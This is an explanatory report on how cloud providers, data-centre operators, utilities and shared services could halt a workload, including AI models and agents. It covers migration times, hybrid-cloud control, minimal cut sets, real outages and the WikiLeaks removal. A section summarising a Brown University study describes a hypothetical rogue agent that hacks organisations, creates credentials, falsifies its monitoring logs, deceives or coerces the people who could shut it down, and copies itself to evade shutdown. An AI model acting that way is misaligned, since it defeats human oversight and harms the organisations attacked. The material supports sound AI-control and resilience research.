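The first obstacle is often the quota, a limit on how many machines of a given type an account may run. A company that has used Google only for backups may have no quota for accelerators there and have to request one. Even with a quota, it may find no chips available. The SkyPilot team needed several attempts to get just eight Nvidia chips at AWS, and a large model may need thousands. Big customers therefore reserve chips long in advance, so a company that suddenly loses its provider has to look for chips that nobody has reserved.

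A halt aimed at one customer is easier to recover from than a general outage. If all of AWS failed, its customers would compete for the same spare machines at Google and Azure. If AWS suspends only the translation company, the spare capacity at the other providers doesn't change.

The available chips may also be the wrong kind. All three large providers rent out Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are available mainly from the companies that designed them. The weights are numbers that any of these chips can load, but the software that computes with them is harder to move. Engineers often write the most heavily used calculations for one kind of chip, and code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, does not run on TPUs or Trainium. General AI frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX can produce a version for other chips, but it may be too slow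 or too expensive until someone tunes it.

The engineers also have to divide the model differently, because the chips have different amounts of memory and different connections between them. Then they have to check the output, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and a small error in choosing each word can noticeably worsen a long answer. A first version for a new chip family could take weeks or months of work (an estimate), though AI coding tools probably shorten this.

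A company that does this work before a halt can move its workload to many more places. Anthropic, for example, could run Claude on spare TPUs or GPUs if it lost its Trainium chips. A company whose code runs only on Trainium depends on Amazon, even if it has a copy of the weights at Google.

### The price of spare capacity

The surest way to have enough chips after a halt is to pay for spare capacity in advance. Suppose a company divides its requests equally among several providers and wants to keep serving every request if it loses any one provider. With two providers, each must be able to carry the whole load, so the company rents twice the capacity it needs at peak demand. With three, each must be able to carry half, so it rents 1.5 times that capacity. In general, with *n* equal providers, the company must rent *n*/(*n* − 1) times the capacity it needs at peak demand.

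Dividing capacity unequally among providers makes this more expensive. The translation company has half its capacity at AWS, so to get through its busiest hour without AWS, it would have to add capacity elsewhere equal to 20% of its current total.

AWS charges the same hourly price for an on-demand capacity reservation whether or not the customer uses the machines, so reserving enough capacity for a full-size second copy costs as much as running one. This helps explain why customers often settle for a smaller standby and hope to find the remaining capacity when they need it.

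AI companies can also free up chips that are already in use. A company that trains one model at Oracle and serves another from AWS could pause the training and use Oracle's chips to answer requests, if its software supports them. It could also reduce its demand for chips by limiting free users or switching everyone to a smaller model. So a halt by one provider might delay the next model but leave paying clients with almost normal service.

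### Four workloads compared

In the table, a prepared customer has tested files, current data and enough machines or reservations at a second provider. An unprepared customer has only a surviving copy of the code and data somewhere. All times start from the decision to move.

| Workload | What must move | Likely bottleneck | Recovery if prepared | Recovery if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent program that calls a hosted model | Code, settings, keys and notes on its task | People, or access to the model | About 10 minutes or less (based on Gokhale's blog) | Hours (estimate) |
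| Serving a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB of weights and the serving software | Suitable chips | Seconds if live copies have room; otherwise up to a few hours (estimate) | Days to months (estimate) |
| Frontier training run | A 12–16 TB checkpoint (estimate), code and up to several PB of data | Thousands of connected chips | Hours to days (estimate) | Months (estimate) |
| Database of 50 TB | All the data and the latest changes | Copying and checking the data | Minutes with a live copy (estimate) | About a day at 10 Gbps (estimate) |

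Only the ten-minute figure comes from measuring an actual move between providers, and that move was of a blog, not an agent. The comparison is still reasonable because an agent program that queries a hosted model needs no accelerators of its own and can run on almost any rented machine, or even a laptop. If software detects the halt and starts the replacement, there is no human delay either. A halt therefore delays this kind of workload the least, unless the hosted model's operator also refuses to serve it.

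The large model is almost as quick to copy but much harder to run. The engineers need to send the weights between clouds only once, because they can make further copies inside the new provider's network. Each group of chips then loads its own copy, which takes minutes over a fast connection. If chips are already available, most of the remaining time goes into starting and testing the software. Otherwise the engineers have to wait for chips, and a faster link won't shorten the delay.

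A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, from which it can resume after a fault. The checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it includes extra numbers that the training method keeps for each parameter. With common settings it takes 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 12 to 16 TB for a trillion parameters. Sending it takes about 20 minutes at 100 Gbps and three to four hours at 10 Gbps.

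The training data is larger still, but the run reads it gradually, so training can resume before all of it has arrived. If a run reads 10 PB once over 100 days, it uses data at an average of 9.3 Gbps, which a 100 Gbps line could easily supply. But the company probably can't quickly find another building with thousands of free chips of the right type and a fast network between them. Until it does, the run stays at its last checkpoint, so a halt may be more effective against training than against a service with live copies elsewhere.

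Copying the database takes up much of the time. At 10 Gbps, 50 TB takes about 11 hours to copy, and the engineers then have to restore and check it. Keeping a live copy at the second provider avoids this delay, but the company has to decide how closely that copy should follow the original. If every change must wait until both copies have confirmed it, the company loses no data in a halt, but every change is slower. Okuri measured a round trip of about 10 milliseconds between AWS and Google in Oregon. A client saving one preferred term won't notice that, but a program that makes 100,000 changes one after another would spend an extra 17 minutes waiting.

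The company can instead let the second copy lag by a few seconds and risk losing the latest changes. Those changes may reappear if AWS later lifts the suspension. Someone would then have to merge two databases, one with the last changes before the halt and the other with everything since.

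## What can a provider stop on machines outside its own data centres?

The translation company runs some of its servers at head office, where neither AWS nor Google can reach them. If those servers had been part of a provider's hybrid product, the provider might have kept some control over them. These products range from racks that AWS owns and maintains inside the customer's building to Microsoft software that runs on the customer's own hardware with no connection to Microsoft.

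A provider may have up to three kinds of control over machines outside its own data centres. It may be able to stop programs that are already running, prevent changes such as starting another machine or installing an update, or decline to renew a licence or certificate, so that whatever depends on it stops working weeks later.

### Why programs keep running without the control plane

When an engineer requests a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), the control plane chooses a server and sends it the settings and a disk image. The server then runs the virtual machine on its own processor and doesn't need the control plane again until someone wants a change. In Kubernetes, each machine in a cluster similarly keeps a list of the containers it should be running and restarts any that crash, even if it can't reach the software that sent the list.

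Engineers design these systems so that customers' programs keep running when there is a fault in the control plane they depend on. They call this property static stability.

A program can still fail if it needs something at the other end of the link, such as a client database in an AWS region.

A provider can stop programs running in someone else's building only while the customer leaves the connection in place. If AWS suspends an account, it can send the equipment there a command to stop, but the command won't arrive if the customer has already unplugged the cable. Providers write their instructions on lost connections for accidents, such as a builder digging through a cable, rather than for deliberate halts.

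### Racks that AWS owns

AWS keeps the most control over Outposts, racks of its own servers that it installs on the customer's premises. It patches their software, updates their firmware and monitors their health, according to AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*. The control plane stays in an AWS region, so while the link between the Outpost and that region works, AWS could presumably stop a program on the Outpost as easily as one in its own data centre.

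When the link is down, machines that are already running keep running, their storage still works, and staff on the local network can reach them. AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes* warns that requests to start or stop a machine fail during a disconnection, so the customer can't add capacity. Spectro Cloud, which sells software for managing Kubernetes clusters, adds that new logins may fail too, because AWS checks permissions in the region. The rack stores its logs and measurements for up to seven days, so some may be lost in a longer disconnection, leaving AWS with an incomplete record of what the machines did.

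A customer can also run a Kubernetes cluster's management software on the Outpost, and AWS then expects the cluster to remain usable without the link. The load balancer continues to use the encryption certificates it holds in memory. AWS notes that it cannot load replacements, so secure connections would presumably fail once the old certificates expired.

Even cutting the power may not stop a workload permanently. Since November 2024, machines that use a server's built-in disks have been able to recover from a power failure or reboot while disconnected from the region, according to AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024). But equipment may not return to service by itself after a complete outage, according to the maintenance guide.

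AWS could also send technicians, who already visit customers to replace faulty equipment, sometimes within two business days. When they replace a server, they destroy a physical security key, which makes any data left on the machine unreadable. But the customer has to let them in, and a customer who has unplugged the cable to avoid a halt is unlikely to.

### Microsoft's software on the customer's hardware

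With Azure Local, the customer owns the servers and Microsoft supplies the software that runs virtual machines and containers on them. Amazon's EKS Anywhere and some versions of Google Distributed Cloud work in much the same way. Microsoft charges for Azure Local per processor core through the customer's Azure subscription, so the software depends on an account with Microsoft.

If an Azure Local system loses its connection to Azure, all its virtual machines keep running. Microsoft requires the system to synchronise with Azure at least once every 30 days, according to its *Azure Local FAQ*. If the system misses this deadline, it enters a reduced mode in which existing virtual machines run normally but nobody can create new ones until it synchronises again. Microsoft sets no date for the existing machines to stop.

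Kubernetes on Azure Local is less forgiving. The cluster uses certificates that are valid for 30 days, and Microsoft warns that if they expire the cluster may stop functioning, in which case the customer has to delete and redeploy it. Some functions fail as soon as the connection does:

- Engineers can't create, upgrade or delete clusters, because Azure directs those operations.
- They can't add machines by hand, though a cluster with automatic scaling already switched on continues to grow and shrink with demand.
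- They can't log in through Microsoft's identity service, but an administrator's credentials file still works.
- The load balancer continues to distribute requests, but nobody can change its settings.

The same lapse can therefore affect two programs on the same system differently. Suppose the translation company runs its containers on Microsoft's Kubernetes and its payroll in an ordinary virtual machine, and the system last contacts Azure on 1 March. By 31 March the translation service may have failed, while payroll is unaffected. Some Microsoft products that normally run only in Azure need a separate check to run on Azure Local, and Microsoft says this check can also expire after 30 days without contact.

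A provider that waits for certificates to expire gives the customer up to a month's warning. In that time, the translation company could move to Google. It could also keep its servers but end Microsoft's control of them by replacing Microsoft's software with ordinary Kubernetes. An Outposts customer can't replace the software this way, because AWS owns the racks and controls their firmware.

### Software built to run without the provider

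Some customers can't depend on a connection. Microsoft mentions governments, hospitals and banks with strict rules about where data and control must remain, as well as remote sites such as oil rigs. It sells them a version of Azure Local whose control plane runs on the customer's own machines. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) announced in February 2026 that this version was available worldwide. Qualified customers can run large AI models on it while fully disconnected.

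A customer with this version can create virtual machines, manage permissions and store container images and encryption keys without contacting Azure. The version's Kubernetes service was still in preview in April 2026. Microsoft can't stop what is running or prevent most changes, so much of its control is over who gets the software. The customer must show a valid business need for working offline, and Microsoft says it answers applications within 10 business days. The control plane alone requires at least three servers, each with 24 processor cores and 96 GB of memory.

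*Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026), a report for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, calls these requirements burdensome and recommends the product only to customers already invested in Azure Local. After installation, the customer sends Microsoft registration data when renewing its licence. Microsoft's strongest remaining measures are probably to refuse that renewal and to withhold updates and support.

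A customer that runs open-source Kubernetes on its own servers, as the translation company does, has no such licence to renew. The provider may not know what is running there. Providers can estimate how much AI work their customers do from billing records, chip use and network traffic, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these records don't cover machines on a customer's premises.

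The table compares the arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference from how the product works.

| Arrangement | Can the provider stop running programs? | Can it prevent changes? | What lapses without contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Outposts | Probably, while the link is up | Yes | Load-balancer certificates, when they expire |
| Azure Local, virtual machines | Probably, while the link is up | Yes, after 30 days: no new machines | Permission to create machines |
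| Azure Local, Microsoft's Kubernetes | Probably, while the link is up | Mostly, and at once | Certificates after 30 days; the cluster may then fail |
| Azure Local, disconnected version | No | Only by withholding updates | The licence |
| Customer's own Kubernetes | No | No | Nothing that a provider issues |

Chips could one day extend control by lapse to any machine that uses them. Ansari reviews designs in which an AI chip carries a usage allowance that shrinks with each calculation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until someone authorised more, whoever owned it and wherever it was. Whoever issued the authorisations could then stop these chips anywhere by withholding them, a power no cloud provider has today. Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, with another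 four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Some existing Nvidia chips already count their calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them poorly protected against tampering by the chip's owner.

### Who can stop a machine in rented space

Suppose the translation company moves its servers to a colocation site. No cloud provider gains any power over them, but several other organisations do.

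The company itself can still act most quickly and precisely, because an engineer can log in and stop one program or shut down one server. This works unless the company refuses, can't be reached or doesn't know anything is wrong.

The landlord can switch off the electricity to the company's racks. It also runs the building's batteries and generators, so it can cut the backup supply at the same time, without affecting other tenants. It has to know which racks to switch off, which is easy if the company rents directly and harder if the company leases machines from another tenant. The landlord may want a court order first, to avoid a lawsuit from the company.

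A network carrier can disconnect the line it supplies, but this only blocks access. The servers may also have lines from other carriers, and one remaining line is enough for an AI agent to keep communicating.

The electricity supplier can cut power to the building, but this affects every tenant, and the landlord's generators then start. A court can't cut anything off itself, but it can order any of the other parties to do so once somebody has identified the machines and made the case.

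### The Brown University study

In October 2026 a group at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab examined how well these options would work in the United States against an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, with the most precise first:

1. The AI's developer, or the company using it, detects the problem.
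2. The developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel network companies and the colocation operator to disconnect it.
6. Authorities have the site cut off from the electricity grid.

In their main scenario, no cloud provider has a control plane to use. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model from a leading developer, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to operate the agent or the hardware, which rules out the third step.

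Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing arrangements. The second step fails because nobody has a full list of these credentials to revoke. The agent also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs.

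Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Cutting the power is also useful only if someone can identify the hardware and the system can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. This is a severe limitation, because a prepared customer can rebuild a small program on another cloud in about ten minutes. The scenario best fits an agent that needs a large model and has no spare accelerators waiting elsewhere.

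The less drastic steps might fail for four reasons. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to act. The agent may be using the system's credentials and monitoring against its operators. The people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these problems would not have to coincide by chance, because a capable, hostile system would try to cause all four at once, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown.

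They then identify five ways an order to cut the electricity could fail, including difficulty finding the building where the agent is running, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. A finished model is harder to locate than one in training because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The model could therefore be running at any of a larger number of sites, which are smaller and easier to overlook.

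Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and disconnection from the grid would be a weak fallback at best. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), a news report on the study, explains that American electricity rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Their drafters didn't foresee that something happening autonomously inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually obtain a court order, but a rogue agent could copy itself in the meantime.

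Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. In their scenario, the colocation operator can cut both the grid supply and the backup, so a fast, lawful way to instruct the operator would probably achieve more than new powers over the utility. It would still fail if the operator were unreachable or if the agent had compromised the operator's systems.

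### Generators and off-grid sites

Data centres have batteries and generators because losing power for even a second can crash their servers. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports that data centres in Loudoun County, Northern Virginia, used backup power for several days after a fire disabled a substation that supplied them in the summer of 2025.

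Data centres can also leave the grid without an order from a utility. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how they removed 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) uses the incident to argue for rules on how data centres behave when the supply is disturbed. Grid operators worry about such events because a sudden drop in demand can destabilise the supply for everyone else. An order to disconnect a very large data centre would carry a similar risk unless the grid operator had time to prepare.

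American officials have already moved large electricity users off the grid to free up power for other customers. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that homes would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October authorised an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Such orders don't halt the computing, because the data centres keep running on their generators. To stop a workload, someone would also have to turn off the generators or wait for their fuel to run out. Anyone with the access to do that could probably turn off only the servers running the workload instead,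 and leave other customers' servers on.

Some planned sites would have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas that would run on its own gas-fired power. About 30 miles away, Microsoft and the oil company Chevron are developing another, with a capacity of roughly 2 gigawatts. Amazon and Microsoft could still halt workloads at their own sites. But if they refused or had lost control of their systems, no utility could cut the power, and officials would have to turn to whoever ran the generators or supplied the gas.

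## What do copies on different providers still depend on in common?

The translation company runs its model at AWS, at Google Cloud and in its own server room, so neither cloud provider can stop all three copies by acting on its own machines. But the company probably has one domain name, one login service for its staff and one repository for its code. If any of these fails, or whoever runs it refuses to serve the company, that can affect every copy at once.

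A company may not know what its copies share. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes an application that stores its data with two cloud companies in case one fails. Both rely on a third company, so the application goes down when the third company fails. The application's owner couldn't have known about this dependency, because the contracts between the cloud companies are private. The shared part can also be physical. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes a storm in Dublin that knocked out a power source and its backup generator, which took down both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the area for many hours.

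### Minimal cut sets

Engineers can find weak points like these by listing what each copy needs. A workload runs if at least one copy has everything on its list, so stopping the workload means taking something necessary away from every copy. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose joint loss stops every copy, but if any one of them still works, at least one copy keeps running.

Suppose a workload has three copies:

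| Copy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud A, login service L, name service D |
| 2 | Cloud B, login service L, name service D |
| 3 | Server room C, name service D |

All three copies need D, so losing D alone stops them all. If D still works, copy 3 stops only when C does. Stopping copies 1 and 2 as well requires losing either L, which they share, or both A and B. The minimal cut sets are therefore {D}, {L, C} and {A, B, C}. Losing A, L and C would also stop every copy, but that set isn't minimal because losing L and C is enough.

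The owner of this workload pays for three places to run it, but one supplier, D, can still halt it. A fourth copy at another cloud wouldn't help much if it also needed L and D, because it would add one member to {A, B, C} and leave {D} and {L, C} unchanged.

### Running, being reached and being rebuilt

Losing a domain name doesn't stop a program. If a translation company runs copies of its service on three providers and its domain name disappears, new clients can't find the service, but all three copies keep running and would answer anyone who already had a numerical address. An AI agent that only makes outgoing calls has no clients to lose and may not detect the loss. It still has to look up the addresses of the sites it calls, but it normally uses a different service for that than the one that publishes the company's domain name.

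A running program doesn't need the login service if the service only checks the passwords of clients and engineers. But if the service also issues the short-lived credentials that the program uses to read its database, and then stops, the program fails when its last credential expires.

Each copy therefore needs three separate lists of what it needs to keep running, what others need to reach it, and what engineers need to rebuild it. Suppose L checks only people's passwords. Then the only minimal cut set for running is {A, B, C}, so halting the workload requires action at all three sites. The three original sets still apply to reaching the workload. To rebuild it at a new provider, the engineers might need L to sign in and a repository that holds the only copy of the code. Losing either would prevent the rebuild, but losing D would not.

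Railway hosts other companies' programs on Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026. Everything Railway ran on Google's machines stopped. Programs at AWS and on Railway's own hardware kept running, and at first clients could still reach them because the machines that direct traffic had stored a list of routes. But the software that issued new routes ran at Google. The stored routes began to expire about 25 minutes after the first alarm, and eventually nobody could reach any program on Railway, including those still running.

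Google had already restored access to the account by then, but this didn't help at first because the machines were still stopped, and the disks, machines and network each had to recover separately. Railway began to serve traffic again about three hours after the routes started to expire. Its systems then sent so many repeated requests to GitHub, the code-hosting service it relied on for rebuilding, that GitHub began to limit them, which blocked some logins and all new builds for a time. Railway had paid for redundant network links between all three sites, but it still depended on Google to find each program. Khanduri and De Arkland blame that dependency for the outage and say Railway is removing it.

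### The services that copies commonly share

The table lists what usually happens when a workload loses one of these services. A content delivery network is a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors, storing copies of pages and filtering out attacks.

| Shared service | What fails | What carries on | Usual way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | New visits, once stored answers expire | All copies | A new name, which clients have to learn |
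| Content delivery network | Visits that pass through it | The copies behind it | Point the domain name straight at the copies |
| Login service | New logins | Often existing sessions, and programs with their own keys | Emergency accounts at each provider |
| Code and image repositories | New builds, and starts on new machines | Programs already running | Engineers' own copies |
| Infrastructure state file | Planned changes | Everything already built | A backup, or an empty file for a new provider |
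| Certificate issuer | Secure connections, when the current certificate expires | Everything until then | Another issuer |
| Payment | Nothing at first; later, perhaps every account | Everything until a provider suspends service | Another card or bank |
| Hosted model | Every request to the model | The agent's own program, with no answers to act on | Another model |
| People who hold the keys | Changes that only they can make | Everything else | A second key holder |

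Most of these services are needed to reach or rebuild a workload, but an agent needs its hosted model to keep working. If an agent runs at three providers but sends all its questions to one model, the model's developer could leave every copy idle by refusing its requests. A failed payment could also stop every copy if all three providers charge the same company card, but the providers normally send reminders before suspending an account, so this may take weeks.

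A certificate proves to a visitor's browser that a site is genuine. Certificates often last for about three months, and a company whose issuer stops serving it can usually get one elsewhere within minutes. The issuer can also revoke a certificate before it expires, but some programs don't check for this and will keep connecting.

The copies may also depend on the same person, which is easy to overlook. If one engineer holds the only password to the domain registrar and the only key to the backups, the company depends on that engineer as much as on any supplier. The company won't discover this while everything works, because the running copies don't need the engineer.

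### Outages that crossed from one provider to another

Two of the largest outages of 2025 affected many companies that weren't direct customers of the firm at fault.

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud began refusing customers' requests worldwide. According to Google's account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the fault was in the system that checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota. An update to the quota rules contained blank fields, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The checking program crashed wherever it read the blank fields. Google had introduced the program's faulty code region by region as a precaution, but nothing triggered it until the new rules arrived everywhere at once. Copies in two Google regions were therefore less independent than they seemed.

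Machines that customers had already rented kept running, but customers lost much of their ability to make changes or call Google's other services. Some also lost the monitoring they ran at Google. Google's status page was down too, so its first public notice came about an hour late. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the worst-hit region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

The fault spread to Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network and sells login, storage and AI services. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that many Cloudflare products read their settings from a single data store, part of which was hosted by an outside cloud company. They don't name the company, but CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies it as Google Cloud. For about two and a half hours, every request to Cloudflare's AI service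 failed, as did every login that depended on a person's identity. A company that ran all its machines at AWS but used Cloudflare for staff logins could therefore lose those logins because of a fault at Google.

The failure at Cloudflare didn't directly affect its name service or delivery network. Programs that logged in with their own tokens still got through, so an automated agent with a token would have kept its access while a person would have been locked out.

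Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare's data store originally kept everything with two outside cloud companies and could work with either. Keeping the two copies consistent was difficult, so Cloudflare dropped one company earlier in 2025, knowing the risk and regarding the change as temporary. This reduced the store's cut set from two companies to one, and customers had no obvious way to tell. After the outage, Cloudflare couldn't simply resume using the dropped company, because the equipment for using it was gone and the code no longer worked properly, so it built a second store on its own machines.

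Code hosting was affected too. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that GitLab Pages, which publishes websites from customers' repositories, went down completely because it depended on Google's storage.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage on its own network by changing a database's permissions. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The network copied the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that handles traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to many sites saw error pages for about three hours, whichever cloud the sites ran on.

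The sites' own machines could be working normally while visitors saw those error pages. BTW Media reports that OpenAI's website had errors while its mobile apps, its API and the systems behind them kept working. Most new logins through Cloudflare failed, but clients who had logged in before the outage kept their sessions.

### Checking for shared parts without revealing them

A customer can't work out its cut sets without knowing what its providers depend on, which the providers keep confidential. In *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) proposed an audit to look for shared parts before they fail. Zhai's 2015 thesis describes the audit in full.

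In the simpler version, the auditor sees everything. Software lists the network equipment, hardware and programs that each copy uses, and links them in a graph that records which failures cause which others. The auditor then searches the graph for minimal cut sets. An exact search can take impractically long on a big system, so Zhai also tried a random one. Each round uses a coin flip to mark each component as failed or working, checks whether the service would be down, and records the failed components if so. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million rounds found 92% of the minimal cut sets in 90 minutes, while the exact search took over 17 hours.

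Shared parts were common even in small tests. In one real data-centre layout, only 27 of the 190 possible pairs of racks (14%) had no unexpected weak point in common. In a small cloud that Zhai built in a laboratory, the software that places virtual machines put both copies of a storage service on the same server.

Rival providers won't show an auditor everything, so the other version compares their lists in secret:

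1. Each provider lists its components under standard names, such as a router's address or a program's name and version.
2. It encrypts every name with its own key, shuffles the list and passes it on.
3. The next provider encrypts and shuffles the list again, until every list has been through every provider.
4. The providers compare the results. The encryption gives the same output whichever order they use their keys in, so identical components still match, though nobody can read them.

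The customer gets a similarity score, which is the number of components that all the providers share divided by the number of distinct components across all their lists. If one provider lists 60 components, another lists 50, and 10 appear on both lists, there are 100 distinct components and the score is 0.1. Zhai used four storage programs to stand in for four providers and compared the software packages they depend on. Pairs scored from 0.14 to 0.51. With three providers and 100,000 components each, the calculations took about 200 seconds.

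A low score can be misleading. If two providers had thousands of different components but shared one name service, their score would be close to zero even though losing that service would cut off both. The score also covers only the components that providers list. Providers may not know which tunnel their cables run through, and they could leave out components to look more independent. Zhai suggests that providers sign and keep their lists so that an inspector can check them later.

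Audits also go out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) notes that a check before a system goes live can't catch weak points that later updates introduce, and proposes a new audit after each important change. An audit of Cloudflare's data store in 2024, for example, would presumably have found two storage companies.

Someone who wants to stop a workload could use the same analysis to find the fewest parties they would need to approach. They would need the version in which the auditor sees everything, because the secret comparison doesn't identify the shared components. Neither version would show which accounts at different providers belong to the same customer.

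### Shared services as places to stop a workload

In the worked example, persuading one name service to act is usually quicker than persuading two cloud providers and the owner of a server room. But the name service can only block access to the workload. That may be enough if the harm depends on visitors, as with a fraudulent website, but it does little against an agent that breaks into other systems by making outgoing calls. For that agent, the useful shared services are the ones it needs to run, such as a hosted model or a service that renews its credentials.

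How much a shutoff harms others depends on whether the service can single out the customer. A registrar can disable one domain name, and a login service can close one account, without affecting anybody else. If the agent uses stolen accounts or hides behind another customer, the service may have to block many innocent users or shut down altogether. The Cloudflare outages give some idea of the disruption this could cause. The one in November interrupted sites all over the world, and another serious one on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes. Few officials would deliberately order a similar disruption to stop a single workload.

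Customers can also replace many shared services faster than they can replace a cloud. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including what emergency domain name or routing changes they had made and whether anyone had set up new vendor accounts "just for now". A company can bypass its delivery network by pointing its domain name directly at its own servers. Many Cloudflare customers would have found this difficult during the outage because the login page for their settings relied on a Cloudflare product that was also down. A customer whose domain was registered with another company could still move it to another name service.

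People would probably find a way round a deliberate block faster than they did round these outages. The outages lasted hours, and most companies could reasonably expect the service to come back if they waited. A company that knew its account was closed for good would have no reason to wait.

Cutting off shared services may do more to prevent a rebuild than to stop what is already running. Suppose the two clouds and the server room's owner stop all three copies, and the login service and the code repository close the customer's accounts at the same time. The customer's engineers then have to find emergency passwords and old copies of the code before they can start again. Dependencies like these turned a brief suspension at Railway into an outage of about eight hours, even though everyone was trying to restore service.

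Closing a login service can backfire, though, because the workload's own engineers may need it to shut the workload down. During the June outage, an emergency switch that lets Cloudflare's customers disconnect its network software from their devices stopped working because it depended on the data store that had failed. After the outages in November and December, Cloudflare set out to remove circular dependencies from its emergency procedures, and in 2026 it announced that it had finished. Anyone planning to stop a workload by closing a shared service would first have to check which other switches depend on that service.

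Anyone trying to halt the workload would also need a way to tell whether it had stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues say that verification should be settled before anyone issues a shutdown order, as should the source of the incident and who controls the least disruptive means of shutdown. From outside, a workload that has lost its domain name or network routes looks the same as one that has stopped. Visitors to Railway's programs got a "not found" error while many of those programs were still running, which only someone with access to the machines could have known.

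## What happened when a provider failed or cut a customer off?

A prepared company can rebuild a small program at another provider in about ten minutes, but only if that provider accepts it as a customer. Finding a willing provider has made a large difference in practice. After Amazon dropped them, the website WikiLeaks returned within hours, while the social network Parler was offline for five weeks, even though Parler said it had designed its software so that it could leave Amazon.

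### A website that moved within hours

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing a collection of US diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its site with traffic to knock it offline, and it moved some of its data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon removed WikiLeaks on 1 December. CRN's *Amazon*, a news report on the removal, quotes the company as saying that WikiLeaks was not following its terms of service. No court had ordered the removal. According to PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010), US senator Joe Lieberman, who had already called for the government to shut the site down, welcomed Amazon's decision and urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it too.

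The Associated Press (2010) reported that the WikiLeaks site was unavailable for several hours and then moved back to its previous host, Bahnhof in Sweden. But Benkler (2011), in *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act*, says it moved to OVH, a French hosting company. Both may be right, since Mail & Guardian's *WikiLeaks site back with new address after shutdown* (2010) mentions that a network trace two days after the removal pointed to servers in both countries.

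Other companies followed Amazon over the next three weeks, and Benkler records how WikiLeaks responded to each:

- EveryDNS, the American company that handled the site's domain name, stopped directing visitors to it. WikiLeaks posted its numerical addresses on Twitter and had a Swiss domain name working six hours later. The Swiss name service refused to drop it.
- OVH removed the site's content on 5 December, after a French minister had called on it to do so. WikiLeaks moved to servers owned by a Swedish political party, and later to a commercial host in Sweden.
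- PayPal, MasterCard and Visa stopped processing donations between 4 and 7 December. WikiLeaks had no effective response and lost 80–90% of its revenue in the first two months.
- Apple removed an iPhone app, made by someone else, for searching the cables. WikiLeaks could do nothing about that either, but the documents were still on the web.

The cables were easy to keep online because they didn't change. Volunteers could set up thousands of copies of the site, each with its own host, without coordinating with one another. The translation company couldn't do this with its client database because the copies would soon differ.

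Benkler, who considers the campaign an attack on press freedom, concludes that its technical side failed almost entirely. He thinks the payment companies did much more damage because there were so few of them that two or three refusals were enough. A business that rents expensive chips by the hour would run out of money much sooner than a website, which can survive for a while on volunteers and donated servers.

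### A customer that few companies would host

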